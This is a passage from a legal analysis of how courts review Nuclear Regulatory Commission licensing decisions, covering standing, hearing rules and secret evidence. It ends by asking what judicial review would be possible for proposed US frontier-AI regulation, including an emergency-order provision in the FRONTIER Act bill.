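A wide margin also offers less protection if the model omits an important kind of accident. In *Limerick*, Becker recalled that reviewers in the 1970s had found enormous room for error in such estimates and could not tell whether the figures were too high or too low. The NRC dealt with this in its 2024 study by discussing the uncertainties in detail and choosing assumptions that tended to overstate the risk.

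### The challengers' reply

At the October 2025 hearing, Judge Millett asked how a risk assessment could be reasonable "if it's not looking at the risk to come", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear License Renewal Case Hinges on Scope of Future Risk* (2025). She was on the panel that ruled unanimously for the NRC nine months later.

Her question is hardest to answer for climate change. The NRC found from existing data that storms and floods usually add much less to the risk than earthquakes and fires. It declined to model how storms might change, citing that margin, its rules requiring plants to withstand natural hazards, and its plan to revisit the study every ten years. Data on past storms are a poor guide to future ones, much as past leaks were in 2012. The NRC won this time because the margin could absorb a large error. Garcia also noted that nobody had offered any estimate, "or even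 speculation", that climate change could use up much of that margin.

In Beyond Nuclear's *Court says NRC doesn’t have to factor climate extremes into licensing*, the group's Paul Gunter called it "shocking" that the court had accepted the NRC's argument. He objected that the judges had asked whether the review was "reasonably explained" instead of evaluating the real risks. He described their approach fairly, but the law required it, so his complaint is better directed at Congress. A future challenger would have a better chance with an expert's estimate that ageing or storms could raise the risk fiftyfold at a particular plant, because the NRC would find it hard to dismiss that estimate just by mentioning its margin.

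### What the agencies did next

The NRC kept its original result in most of the cases it had to reconsider. Six months after the *Limerick* ruling, NRC staff published a study of the design changes in the *Final Environmental Statement related to the operation of Limerick Generating Station* (1989). They first asked whether each change would cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem avoided, a unit of total radiation dose to a population. Seven changes passed, and the plant already had two of them. The staff found no clear basis for requiring the other five. They relied partly on the company's newer risk estimates, which were about four times lower than their own, but admitted they had not verified them.

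The ruling also affected other plants. According to a later NRC staff paper, it effectively required the agency to consider some design changes of this kind in its environmental reviews. But the NRC does not make a plant repeat the analysis to renew its licence. The D.C. Circuit upheld that policy in 2016, in a case about Limerick, and Garcia's 2026 opinion upheld it again.

After *Brodsky*, the NRC invited comments on the fire exemption and received 135, most opposed. It left the exemption unchanged, and a district judge upheld it, according to Mid-Hudson News' *Judge upholds fire protection exemptions for Indian Point*. For Diablo Canyon, the NRC wrote a supplementary assessment. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC*, Judge Thomas (2011) rejected the group's second challenge, which was partly about access to secret evidence.

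The 2012 ruling on used fuel was more disruptive because the court vacated the rule. The NRC's *Waste Confidence* records that the Commission stopped all licensing activities that relied on the rule. The agency issued no final licences in those cases until it finished its new study in 2014. The Yucca Mountain ruling changed the safety standard itself. After most of its defeats, the NRC could keep its decision by giving better reasons, but the EPA could not keep its old limit that way. The EPA (2008) issued amended limits, which now cover a million years, though the repository has never opened.

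These cases cannot show how often the NRC wins, since several are well known because it lost. A fair success rate must count every petition, including those that courts dismissed without considering the merits. The court of appeals dismissed Brodsky's first petition this way in 2009 because it had no jurisdiction over exemptions. Many rulings are also partial wins for the NRC. In *Limerick*, it defeated the claims about sabotage and long-term economic damage, as well as most of a prisoner's objections to the evacuation plan for a nearby prison. In the Yucca Mountain case, it lost only on the time limit it had copied from the EPA, and in *Brodsky* only on public involvement.

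## Who can sue, and over what?

Courts review the NRC's reasons only if an eligible challenger sues in time. For a reactor or a waste store, only the applicant and opponents whom the NRC has admitted to its own proceeding can challenge the licence itself. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that this rule barred Texas from challenging the NRC's licence for a used nuclear fuel store in the state.

### A stake and a deadline

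The Constitution lets federal courts decide only real disputes, so a challenger must show an injury that the decision causes and a court order could relieve. People who live near a nuclear site can usually do this. In *Beyond Nuclear v. NRC* (2024), Judge Rao of the D.C. Circuit accepted sworn statements from people who lived or worked a few miles from a planned waste storage site in New Mexico and feared radiation and lower property values, so the groups they belonged to or worked for could sue on their behalf. This case is separate from Beyond Nuclear's later challenge over accident risk.

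The deadline comes from the Hobbs Act, a 1950 statute that sends challenges to the NRC's final licensing orders directly to the courts of appeals. Challengers have 60 days from the order to file, even if it affects nobody until later. The APA's usual six-year limit, by contrast, starts only when the decision injures the challenger.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the 60-day deadline for legal challenges kept the Ninth Circuit from reviewing a safety question that worried the judges. The owner of California's Diablo Canyon plant had repeatedly postponed removing a capsule of test metal from one of its reactors. Such capsules show how brittle radiation has made the steel vessel around the core. The NRC approved delays in 2008, 2010, 2012 and 2023, and refused the opponents' request for a hearing on the last one. They had missed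 the deadline for challenging all four approvals, so the court could review only the refusal of a hearing. The judges thought the NRC had given enough notice by posting the approvals in its online document database.

The refusal was lawful because section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing when the NRC amends a licence, and this plant's licence had never required the company to remove that capsule. The judges said they shared the group's safety concerns, since the company had not tested a capsule from the reactor for about two decades. They denied the petition but warned that another delay could leave a renewed licence open to challenge.

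### The contention test

The NRC admits a contention only if it rests on facts or expert opinion and shows a genuine dispute with the application about something that matters to the decision. When Holtec International applied to build the store in Lea County, New Mexico, the NRC rejected every contention its opponents submitted.

The Sierra Club and its allies cited a 2018 Stanford University report on earthquakes in the region. The NRC found no conflict between this report and the 2016 government survey Holtec had used, because the report identified no later earthquakes near the site. Both sources indicated that no nearby fault had been active in the last 1.6 million years. The groups' expert, George Rice, objected that Holtec had relied on only one effective well to look for shallow groundwater. Holtec had monitored five wells during drilling and submitted the data, which Rice did not address.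 The groups also called it "common sense" that the concrete around the fuel would become radioactive, but offered no evidence of how much waste this would create.

Rao found these rejections reasonable and, judging by her account, most of them were. But the test requires opponents to address a company's data in detail before the NRC's hearing rules entitle them to the company's other documents. Under the 2026 hearing schedules, they have at most 60 days to do this.

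A late contention must be based on new information. After the licensing board had closed the case, Fasken Land and Minerals, a Texas company, tried to question Holtec's account of the mineral rights beneath the site. The NRC replied that Fasken could have done so when Holtec published its first environmental report. The Sierra Club also argued that the NRC had no power to license such a store, but it lost on that point because it had not pursued it in its appeal to the commissioners.

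### What the NRC may keep out of a hearing

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants to rehearse their emergency plans with local authorities before running at full power. In 1982 it decided that licensing boards need not consider the results. Companies held these exercises shortly before start-up, and the agency did not want legal disputes over them to keep finished plants idle. If an exercise went badly, an opponent could still ask the NRC to reopen the case.

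In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984), the D.C. Circuit held that the NRC could not rely on the results of emergency exercises when it licensed a plant while preventing opponents from disputing them at the hearing. Allowing opponents to request that the case be reopened was not an adequate substitute, because the NRC had wide discretion to refuse. But the court left the NRC free to decide that only a fundamental flaw in an emergency plan mattered to the licence, which would let a board ignore minor mishaps during an exercise. The NRC can therefore narrow a hearing by limiting the issues on which its decision depends.

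### Texas and the waste store

In 2018 the company Interim Storage Partners applied to store used fuel in Andrews County, West Texas, hundreds of miles from the nearest power reactor. It planned to hold at least 5,000 metric tons, and possibly up to 40,000. The site is in the Permian Basin, a major oil-producing region.

Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, warned in comments on the NRC's draft environmental study that an accident or terrorist attack at the temporary store could harm the whole country. A state agency added that the store might become permanent. Texas never asked to join the hearing. Fasken, which grazes cattle and runs oil and gas wells in the region, sent comments and also asked to join. The NRC accepted that the store might affect the company but rejected its contentions. The NRC used 173 of the 684 pages in its final environmental study to summarise and answer public comments.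 It issued a 40-year licence in September 2021, and the D.C. Circuit upheld Fasken's exclusion in January 2023.

Texas and Fasken also sued in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. They argued that federal law does not let a private company store used fuel away from a reactor. The court agreed and vacated the licence in August 2023. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed 6–3, without deciding whether the NRC had the power to issue the licence.

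Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion rested on the word "party". The APA lets an aggrieved "person" sue, but the Hobbs Act, which Congress passed four years later, uses the word "party". Section 189 requires the NRC to admit an affected person "as a party". Kavanaugh concluded that someone other than the applicant becomes a party only when the NRC admits them. He compared commenting on a draft study to filing a brief in somebody else's lawsuit. Anyone the NRC excludes can ask a court to review the exclusion, but Fasken had already tried that and lost.

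Texas and Fasken also argued that courts can always stop an agency from acting wholly outside its powers, even if no statute lets the challenger sue. Kavanaugh replied that this exception applies only when an agency breaks a specific prohibition and the challenger has no other adequate route to court. Texas and Fasken had another route, which was to seek admission to the NRC's proceeding and appeal if the NRC refused.

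Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He pointed out that a licensing proceeding includes a safety review and an environmental review as well as a hearing. Section 189 provides for a hearing "in" a proceeding, so he thought the hearing was only one part of it. In his view, Texas and Fasken became parties by taking part in the environmental review, on which the licence depended. He compared the majority's reading to letting a fox guard a henhouse, warning that it lets the NRC choose who may sue it by writing strict admission rules.

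Kavanaugh's reading fits the wording of section 189 better, since the section describes how a person becomes a party and does not mention comments. Gorsuch's warning is more persuasive for Fasken than for Texas, which could have applied to become a party but did not. According to the George Washington Law Review, the state's lawyer gave the justices no good explanation for not applying. *A Merits Non-Dodge* (2025), in The Regulatory Review, calls the majority's reasoning formalist and objects that it shields the NRC's licences from challenge.

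Gorsuch also suggested that someone challenge the contention rules directly. Section 189 says the NRC "shall admit" anyone whose interest the proceeding may affect, and it does not mention contentions. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rules in 1990, relying partly on *Chevron* deference. That ruling survives *Loper Bright*, so a challenger would have a better chance in another circuit. Fasken did not raise this argument when it challenged its exclusion.

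### The end of the Holtec litigation

The Fifth Circuit had also vacated Holtec's licence, in March 2024. The NRC's victory over Texas led to the licence being reinstated, according to Exchange Monitor's *Supreme Court declines to hear Beyond Nuclear case on waste storage license*. Beyond Nuclear was still pursuing its own objection, about who would own the fuel. Holtec had first proposed to store only fuel owned by the Department of Energy. The group argued that the Nuclear Waste Policy Act bars the department from taking ownership until a permanent repository exists.

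Holtec conceded that such contracts would be illegal for now, and amended its application to cover privately owned fuel as well. The NRC treated the government contracts as an option that Holtec could use only if Congress changed the law. Rao accepted this in her 2024 ruling. She could not review the licence itself, because the NRC had not admitted Beyond Nuclear as a party, but she could decide whether the NRC should have admitted the group's legal objection. That was a question of law, so she owed the agency no deference. An excluded opponent can therefore still get a court to consider some legal questions by raising them as contentions.

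Beyond Nuclear asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In a supporting brief, New Mexico, Michigan and Utah (2025) called Holtec's permission "a license in search of a home". They feared that whichever state eventually received the storage facility would have no chance to contest the ownership condition. They also complained that the NRC had applied its procedural rules strictly to opponents while letting Holtec plan for contracts that a statute forbids.

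The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 12 January 2026. As usual, it gave no reasons, and a refusal does not endorse the lower court's ruling. The American Nuclear Society's *Supreme Court nixes Beyond Nuclear's CISF challenge* (2026) reports that Holtec was by then pausing the project because of opposition from New Mexico. The state's political resistance had done more to stop the store than any of the lawsuits. The three states' fear is only partly justified. Moving the store would probably require a new or amended licence, which would create a chance to request a hearing about the new site, but the NRC might treat the ownership question as settled.

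### Decisions made without a hearing

In 1981 Joette Lorion asked the NRC to suspend the licence of a reactor at Turkey Point, near Miami, because she believed it was unsafe. The agency refused without a hearing. The D.C. Circuit thought that it had no power to review such a decision and that she should have started in a trial court.

The Supreme Court reversed in *Florida Power & Light v. Lorion* (1985). Justice Brennan thought it would make little sense for the choice of court to depend on whether the NRC had held a hearing. A trial court's main advantage is that it can take evidence, which judges reviewing an agency's record seldom need, and starting there would add another round of litigation.

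Courts have disagreed about whether a challenge to an exemption from NRC rules can go directly to an appeals court. The Second Circuit dismissed Richard Brodsky's first petition over Indian Point, so he had to start in a trial court. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit accepted a direct challenge to the NRC's decision to excuse Diablo Canyon's owner from a deadline for seeking licence renewal. According to a summary by Justia, a legal publisher, the judges treated the exemption as incidental to licensing.

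### Complaints about a plant that is already running

*Lorion* settled which court should hear such a case, but a challenger must also show that the refusal is reviewable. The Supreme Court made this very difficult in *Heckler v. Chaney*, decided the same day. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused a request from death row prisoners to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections, a use the agency had never approved.

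Justice Rehnquist held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. The agency has to decide which violations deserve its limited staff and money, and whether it is likely to win. An agency that declines to act also coerces no one, so a court has less to restrain. He compared the choice to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges. Justice Marshall agreed that the FDA should win but rejected the presumption. He thought courts should review such refusals, though deferentially, because people often ask an agency to act in order to prevent future harm, and he gave an unsafe nuclear plant as one example.

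The presumption defeated a challenge by a group called Public Watchdogs in a dispute about used fuel at San Onofre, a closed plant in California. In *Public Watchdogs v. S. Cal. Edison* (2020), the Ninth Circuit held that the group could not sue in a trial court over the NRC's failure to suspend work there. The group should first have petitioned the NRC under section 2.206 of the agency's regulations, which lets anyone request enforcement. The group had separately filed such a petition, and the NRC had denied it. In January 2021 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the group's challenge to that denial as unreviewable.

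A challenger can overcome the presumption by showing that a statute or other law gives judges a clear standard for when the agency must act. A court may also review the decision if the agency has adopted a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties. Public Watchdogs showed neither. People who ask the NRC to write a new rule are in a better position, because courts do review a refusal, though very deferentially.

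### Is review lopsided?

The table compares what three possible challengers can do.

| | Refused applicant | Neighbour | State where the plant would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming a party | Automatic | Must show a personal stake and submit an admissible contention | Under NRC rules, need not prove a stake but must submit an admissible contention |
| Challenging the licensing decision | Can challenge a refusal | Only if the NRC or a court has admitted them | Only if the NRC or a court has admitted it |
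| If the NRC refuses to admit them | Does not arise | Can challenge the exclusion | Can challenge the exclusion |
| If the NRC will not act against a running plant | Does not arise | Almost no review | Almost no review |

The law favours licence applicants over their opponents, and the imbalance is greatest once a plant is running. A company that the NRC orders to shut down can demand a hearing and go to court, but a neighbour who asks for the same shutdown usually cannot get a court to review the refusal. Officials therefore have more reason to write careful findings when they restrict a company than when they decline to act.

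In practice, refused applicants seldom sue. When the NRC denied the start-up Oklo a licence for a small reactor in 2022 because its application lacked information, the company began preparing a new application. The NRC expects boards to grant hearings in most of the proceedings where someone asks for one, so the contention rules do not keep everyone out.

Opponents can also get into court more easily when the NRC makes a general rule. Kavanaugh noted that submitting a comment may be enough to make someone a party to a rulemaking. Beyond Nuclear did not need an admissible contention to challenge the 2024 accident study, which supported a rule. But people who move near a reactor years later will have missed the 60-day deadline for challenging the rule itself.

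Congress could correct much of the imbalance in licensing by replacing "party" with "person" in the Hobbs Act, which would let affected commenters sue. Letting courts review the NRC's refusals to enforce would be harder, because Congress would first have to specify which safety problems the NRC must act on.

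## How can a court review a decision that rests on secret evidence?

A challenger who is entitled to sue may still have no right to read all the evidence. NRC files contain companies' trade secrets, classified threat assessments and plans for guarding plants. Judges can usually read such material in private, so secrecy seldom puts a decision completely beyond review. But judges rely on challengers to point out an agency's mistakes, and challengers cannot do that with evidence they have never seen.

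### What the NRC may withhold

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), passed in 1966, lets anyone request a federal agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. Three exemptions cover most of the secret material in a reactor case: classified information, information that another statute protects, and trade secrets or confidential business information. In one old letter, the NRC cited all three to withhold parts of a single report and put the rest in its public reading room.

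| Kind of information | Examples | Who outside the government may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | Intelligence about possible attackers, some uranium enrichment technology | People with a security clearance who need it, if the NRC decides that access would not harm national security |
| Safeguards information (unclassified, but protected by the Atomic Energy Act) | Guard positions and alarm layouts at a plant | People who need it and have passed a background check |
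| Trade secrets and confidential business information | Fuel designs, computer codes, costs | Parties to a hearing, under a protective order, or everyone if the public interest in disclosure is greater |

Agencies sometimes also withhold facts that are harmless on their own because an attacker could combine them into something useful. The NRC's commissioners once asked an agency task force how far they could extend this "mosaic" argument. It is hard to test because a judge would have to see all the facts to know whether combining them would help an attacker.

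### Tools for reviewing secret material

A protective order lets the other side's lawyers and experts read a document if they promise to use it only in that case. The board can close the hearing while it discusses the document. If the evidence is classified, the lawyers and experts also need security clearances. In court, the agency can file a sealed record for the judges and a redacted one for everyone else. It may even ask the judges to read material that the other side's lawyers cannot see.

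The agency can also list each document it is withholding, with the legal ground for withholding it, and publish a version of its reasons without the sensitive details. People may disagree about which details are sensitive. In 2004 the National Academy of Sciences wrote a classified report on the safety of used-fuel storage. The Academy published an unclassified version the following year, after a dispute with the NRC over what that version could include.

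Judges sometimes decline to look at secret material. In 1986, opponents of the Diablo Canyon plant wanted the D.C. Circuit to read the transcripts of a closed NRC meeting. The full court held that challengers must first produce independent evidence of wrongdoing, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. This rule protects frank discussion among the commissioners, but it defeats a challenger when the only evidence of wrongdoing is in the transcript.

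### Designs that a company wants to protect

Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, regularly gave the NRC technical information that it did not want its competitors to see. In 1976 the agency revised its rule on such documents. A company that wanted secrecy had to explain in an affidavit how disclosure would hurt its competitive position. The NRC then decided whether the public's right to know the basis for a decision outweighed the company's concern. If the NRC rejected the request, it had to give reasons and wait at least 30 days, during which the company could take the document back. But a company could not take back information that became the basis for a final rule.

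Westinghouse sued. The Atomic Energy Act let the NRC use a licence holder's technical information only for national defence and public health and safety, and Westinghouse argued that publishing it was not such a use. Judge Gibbons disagreed in the Third Circuit's *Westinghouse Electric Corporation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1977). He reasoned that Congress had given the public a role in licensing and a right to go to court partly to promote safety, so publishing the basis for a decision could serve safety too.

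The company also objected that it had to choose between revealing its secrets and staying silent while the NRC wrote a rule. Gibbons replied that due process may entitle a company to a hearing, but not "to be heard in secret", because other people could then never challenge what it had told the agency.

A company has the right to take documents back, but the NRC does not formally consider a document that the company has withdrawn. A company that wants the agency to rely on its data must therefore leave the data in the record, where a court can at least read it under seal.

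A few years later, General Electric had to hand over an internal report under subpoena during a licensing hearing. The NRC decided to release the report and refused to let the company take it back, without issuing an opinion. The Seventh Circuit saw no apparent violation of FOIA or the agency's rules in the release, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *General Elec. Co. v. NRC* (1984). But the NRC had explained so little that the judges had to work out its grounds for themselves.

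### Safety reports given in confidence

After the Three Mile Island accident, the companies that run American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety. INPO collects candid accounts of mishaps from plant workers and sends reports to its members. It also gave the reports to the NRC, on condition that the agency would not pass them on without permission. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, requested copies under FOIA.

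When the full D.C. Circuit decided *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), courts treated business information as confidential only if disclosure would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the provider's competitive position. The court kept this test for information that companies must provide. By seven votes to four, it adopted an easier test for information they volunteer, which is confidential if the provider would not normally make it public. The court found that the reports at issue, from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), met the easier test.

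Critical Mass warned that an agency and an industry could keep information secret by agreeing to call it voluntary. The NRC had conceded that it could force its licence holders to produce the reports. The group also alleged that the agency had dropped plans for much wider mandatory reporting once INPO offered to run a voluntary system. Judge Buckley replied that FOIA does not oblige an agency to use its powers in whatever way gives the public the most information.

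Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented. She thought the new test left nobody to check whether the secrecy served any purpose. The public wanted these reports to find out how well the NRC responded to warnings, the kind of question Congress passed FOIA to answer.

Some evidence supports her concern. In 1991 GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that about 12 times in two years the NRC had not issued a public notice about a possible safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry. The public may not have known of those warnings. Public Citizen compared 56 of INPO's reports and evaluations with the NRC's own assessments of the same plants. It concluded that the NRC had failed to address problems in all eight areas that INPO examined, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. Public Citizen was hardly neutral, and the secrecy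 made it difficult for anyone else to check its conclusion.

### Argus: the easier test spreads

The Supreme Court later rejected the harm test altogether. The case began when the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps every year. A trial judge found that disclosure might do the shops some competitive harm but not "substantial" harm, and ordered the department to release the figures.

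In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), Justice Gorsuch wrote for six Supreme Court justices that "confidential" means private or secret. Business information qualifies at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. He left open whether the promise is necessary. He also saw no good reason to define the word differently for information that companies submit voluntarily and information that they must submit. The result in *Critical Mass* therefore stands, but the D.C. Circuit's distinction between voluntary and required information has lost most of its importance, because companies can now keep required information secret almost as easily.

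Justice Breyer would have required proof that disclosure would cause genuine economic harm, though the harm would not have to be substantial or competitive. He feared that the public would otherwise lose information because of "convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia". In *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019), the Congressional Research Service expected less disclosure to the public but thought companies might share more with the government.

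A 2016 amendment to FOIA may partly address Breyer's concern, though it did not apply to the newspaper's older request. To withhold information under the exemption, an agency must now reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. Judges have disagreed about what this requires for business information.

A regulator can also prevent the problem. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, information is no longer confidential if the agency warned companies beforehand that it would publish what they submitted. A regulator that wants the public to see safety test results should therefore tell companies this before requesting the results.

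### Attack scenarios at Diablo Canyon

FOIA governs what the general public may see. In the dispute over terrorism at Diablo Canyon, the NRC refused to show any more than that to people who had joined the licensing case. After the 2006 ruling that the NRC could not simply refuse to consider an attack on the used-fuel store there, its staff published a new assessment. The staff examined "plausible" attacks, including a large aircraft and a ground assault, and estimated that the nearest resident would receive less than 5 rem of radiation, the annual limit for an American nuclear worker. They did not publish the attack scenarios or the amount of radioactive material they assumed would escape.

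San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, the local group, thought the dose was suspiciously low. It inferred that NRC staff had left out an attack that set fire to the fuel and its zirconium casing, which could contaminate a wide area. The group asked to see the underlying studies in a closed hearing. The NRC refused, arguing that even under a protective order the risk of information leaking outweighed any benefit. But it ordered its staff to list their sources and the FOIA exemption that covered each one, and had a presiding officer check the list.

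In the Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), Judge Thomas upheld the NRC's refusal to hold a closed hearing. He relied on *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), which concerned a Navy site that could store nuclear weapons. In that case, the Supreme Court held that an agency must consider environmental effects even when it cannot publish its analysis, because FOIA governs what NEPA requires an agency to disclose. Thomas saw no reason to treat a party to the case differently from the general public. The Atomic Energy Act did not require a closed hearing either, and *Vermont Yankee* barred the court from requiring one. He accepted that the group's lawyer and expert might already have the necessary clearances, but thought the NRC could still refuse.

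Thomas insisted that the NRC had to consider the group's evidence about a fire, and he found that it had. The staff knew about such scenarios and had assured the commissioners that these did not change the conclusion. The opinion cites this assurance but does not describe any analysis behind it or indicate that the judges read one in private. This is the weakest part of the ruling. The court could have asked for the secret study under seal and checked whether it covered a fire without showing it to the group.

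### When the government acts against a company

The Constitution gives more protection to someone whose property the government takes. Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that screens foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building. President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Ralls had put its case to the committee, but nobody had shown the company the evidence against it.

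In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the procedure behind the President's decision violated due process. The statute barred the court from reviewing the decision itself, but not from asking whether the procedure was constitutional. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2014), the government owed Ralls notice of the action, access to the evidence, and a chance to rebut it. Meeting the committee was not enough, because Ralls "never had the opportunity to tailor its submission" to concerns it did not know about.

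As Morgan Lewis noted, the ruling did not require the government to hand over classified evidence, so a company may still never see the decisive document. The government later gave Ralls some unclassified material, and the case settled in 2015.

A reactor owner whose licence the NRC revoked could probably rely on *Ralls*. A first-time applicant would find that harder, since it does not yet have a licence. Neighbours usually have no property that a licence takes away, so they depend mainly on the hearing rights that the Ninth Circuit read narrowly.

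In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law without considering the classified evidence that the government had submitted and TikTok's lawyers could not read. The law banned the video app unless its Chinese parent company sold it. Using only the public record, the justices found the law justified mainly because China might use the app to collect data on some 170 million Americans. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had left the classified evidence out, since secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

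The Court did not rule out judges' use of secret evidence. It was also reviewing a statute, and Congress does not have to explain itself as an agency does. Because of the *Chenery* rule, an agency with enough public evidence would be wise to state that this evidence justifies the decision by itself. If the agency's reasons depend on a secret finding, the judges will have to examine that finding.

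### Do secret reasons discipline anyone?

Regulators have two main arguments for secrecy. One is that a leak could help an attacker and would be irreversible. This argument is persuasive for guard positions and detailed attack plans, but less so for the general method staff used to choose which attacks to study.

The other argument is that people speak more frankly in confidence. It is plausible, but the courts never properly tested it in *Critical Mass*. In 1991 a panel of the D.C. Circuit asked for testimony from ordinary plant workers on whether confidentiality affected what they told INPO. The full court cancelled that order and relied on "common sense" instead.

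Officials who know that a judge may read their sealed analysis have a reason to get it right, so critics go slightly too far when they object that reasons do not discipline an agency if no outsider can read them. But a judge reading alone can more easily check whether the agency discussed a fire than whether it estimated the fire's effects correctly. To check the estimate, the judge needs an opposing expert. Letting an expert with a security clearance read the file adds a check at modest risk, since the government already trusts that person with other secrets. The NRC would answer that every extra reader increases the risk. That is true, but the same argument would justify refusing every expert in every case.

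Publishing part of the reasoning also helps. Mothers for Peace could challenge the hidden scenarios only because the staff had published a dose. Suppose a regulator announces that the worst of 12 secret scenarios would give the nearest resident 4 rem, against a limit of 5. Outsiders can see that the margin is thin, and an engineer can ask whether slightly stronger winds would push the dose over the limit. They could not do this if the regulator had only called the consequences "acceptable". Even with the figure, outsiders could not tell whether the regulator had left out a worse scenario, so somebody independent would have to read the list.

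## What court review would today's frontier AI rules and bills allow?

For now, a court would find little to review. US officials examine some frontier models before release and have delayed at least one, but mainly by request, and no federal statute requires developers to get their approval. Congress may soon authorize officials to issue orders instead. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, identifies three serious bills on frontier AI, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. How well a court could check that power depends on what officials must put in writing and who may sue.

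### Requests, reviews and a deadline

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up voluntary reviews by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported the same week that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

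A voluntary review can still delay a product. OpenAI planned to release its GPT-5.6 model to everyone at launch, but the government asked it to start with a preview for a small group of trusted partners. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government is now effectively licensing models.

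In October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). It has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

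### Is any of this final agency action?

The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an agency under the APA, so the executive order itself falls outside the act. A challenger could sue an agency that carries out the order, but an agency's decision must have legal consequences to count as final, and a review that a developer may decline creates no legal duty.

The request to OpenAI is a closer case. The APA defines a licence broadly enough to include an "approval" or any "other form of permission". If a developer could show that officials would have punished it for refusing, it could argue that the request was really an order. That would be a more serious problem for the government than inadequate reasons, because section 558(b) of the APA forbids an agency to issue an order without legal authority. If Congress had not given the agency that authority, the agency could not fix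 the problem by explaining its decision better.

The deadline for auditors is the closest to being final, since it sets a specific task and a date. Whether it is final depends on what happens to a developer that has no auditor on 1 January. If nothing happens, the deadline is only a strong request. If an agency cancels the developer's contracts for that reason, the developer could probably challenge the cancellation. The government might also argue that the Force is not an agency, because courts do not apply the APA to White House bodies that only advise the President.

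Lawsuits are unlikely in any case. A lawsuit would have taken OpenAI longer than waiting for clearance did, and the company will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. People who thought the clearance came too early have no order to challenge and no published findings to criticise.

Export controls are even harder to challenge. In June a bipartisan group of members of Congress sent a letter asking for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind an export-control decision on frontier AI, according to Capitol Releases. A letter may have been the best tool available, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the APA, including the sections on judicial review.

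### An emergency order, day by day

The FRONTIER Act would give courts a much fuller basis for review. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July with four other members. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. Most of the bill concerns published safety plans, audits and incident reports. Section 8 of the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

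The Secretary can start with a provisional order, based on only a preliminary determination of risk. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a full finding, with a written statement of its factual basis and the principal reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

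If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and rule by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April, so the Secretary has five days after the latest permitted ruling to issue a final order. That order would run until 14 July at the latest unless renewed.

An agency that missed these dates because it was slow to write its reasons would lose its power over the model until the facts changed. The Secretary cannot issue a final order unless a provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The NRC, by contrast, could usually leave a reactor running while it corrected its explanation.

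At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. The developer gets access to "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no stated exception for classified material. That is more access than the court required in *Ralls*, and the intelligence agencies would probably ask Congress to narrow it.

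### When could a developer go to court?

A developer generally could not sue over a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, because the bill states that a provisional order is not final agency action and bars courts from reviewing it in the meantime. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within 10 days, and could then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Both courts would have to move as fast as they could, but the order would stay in force unless a judge suspended it.

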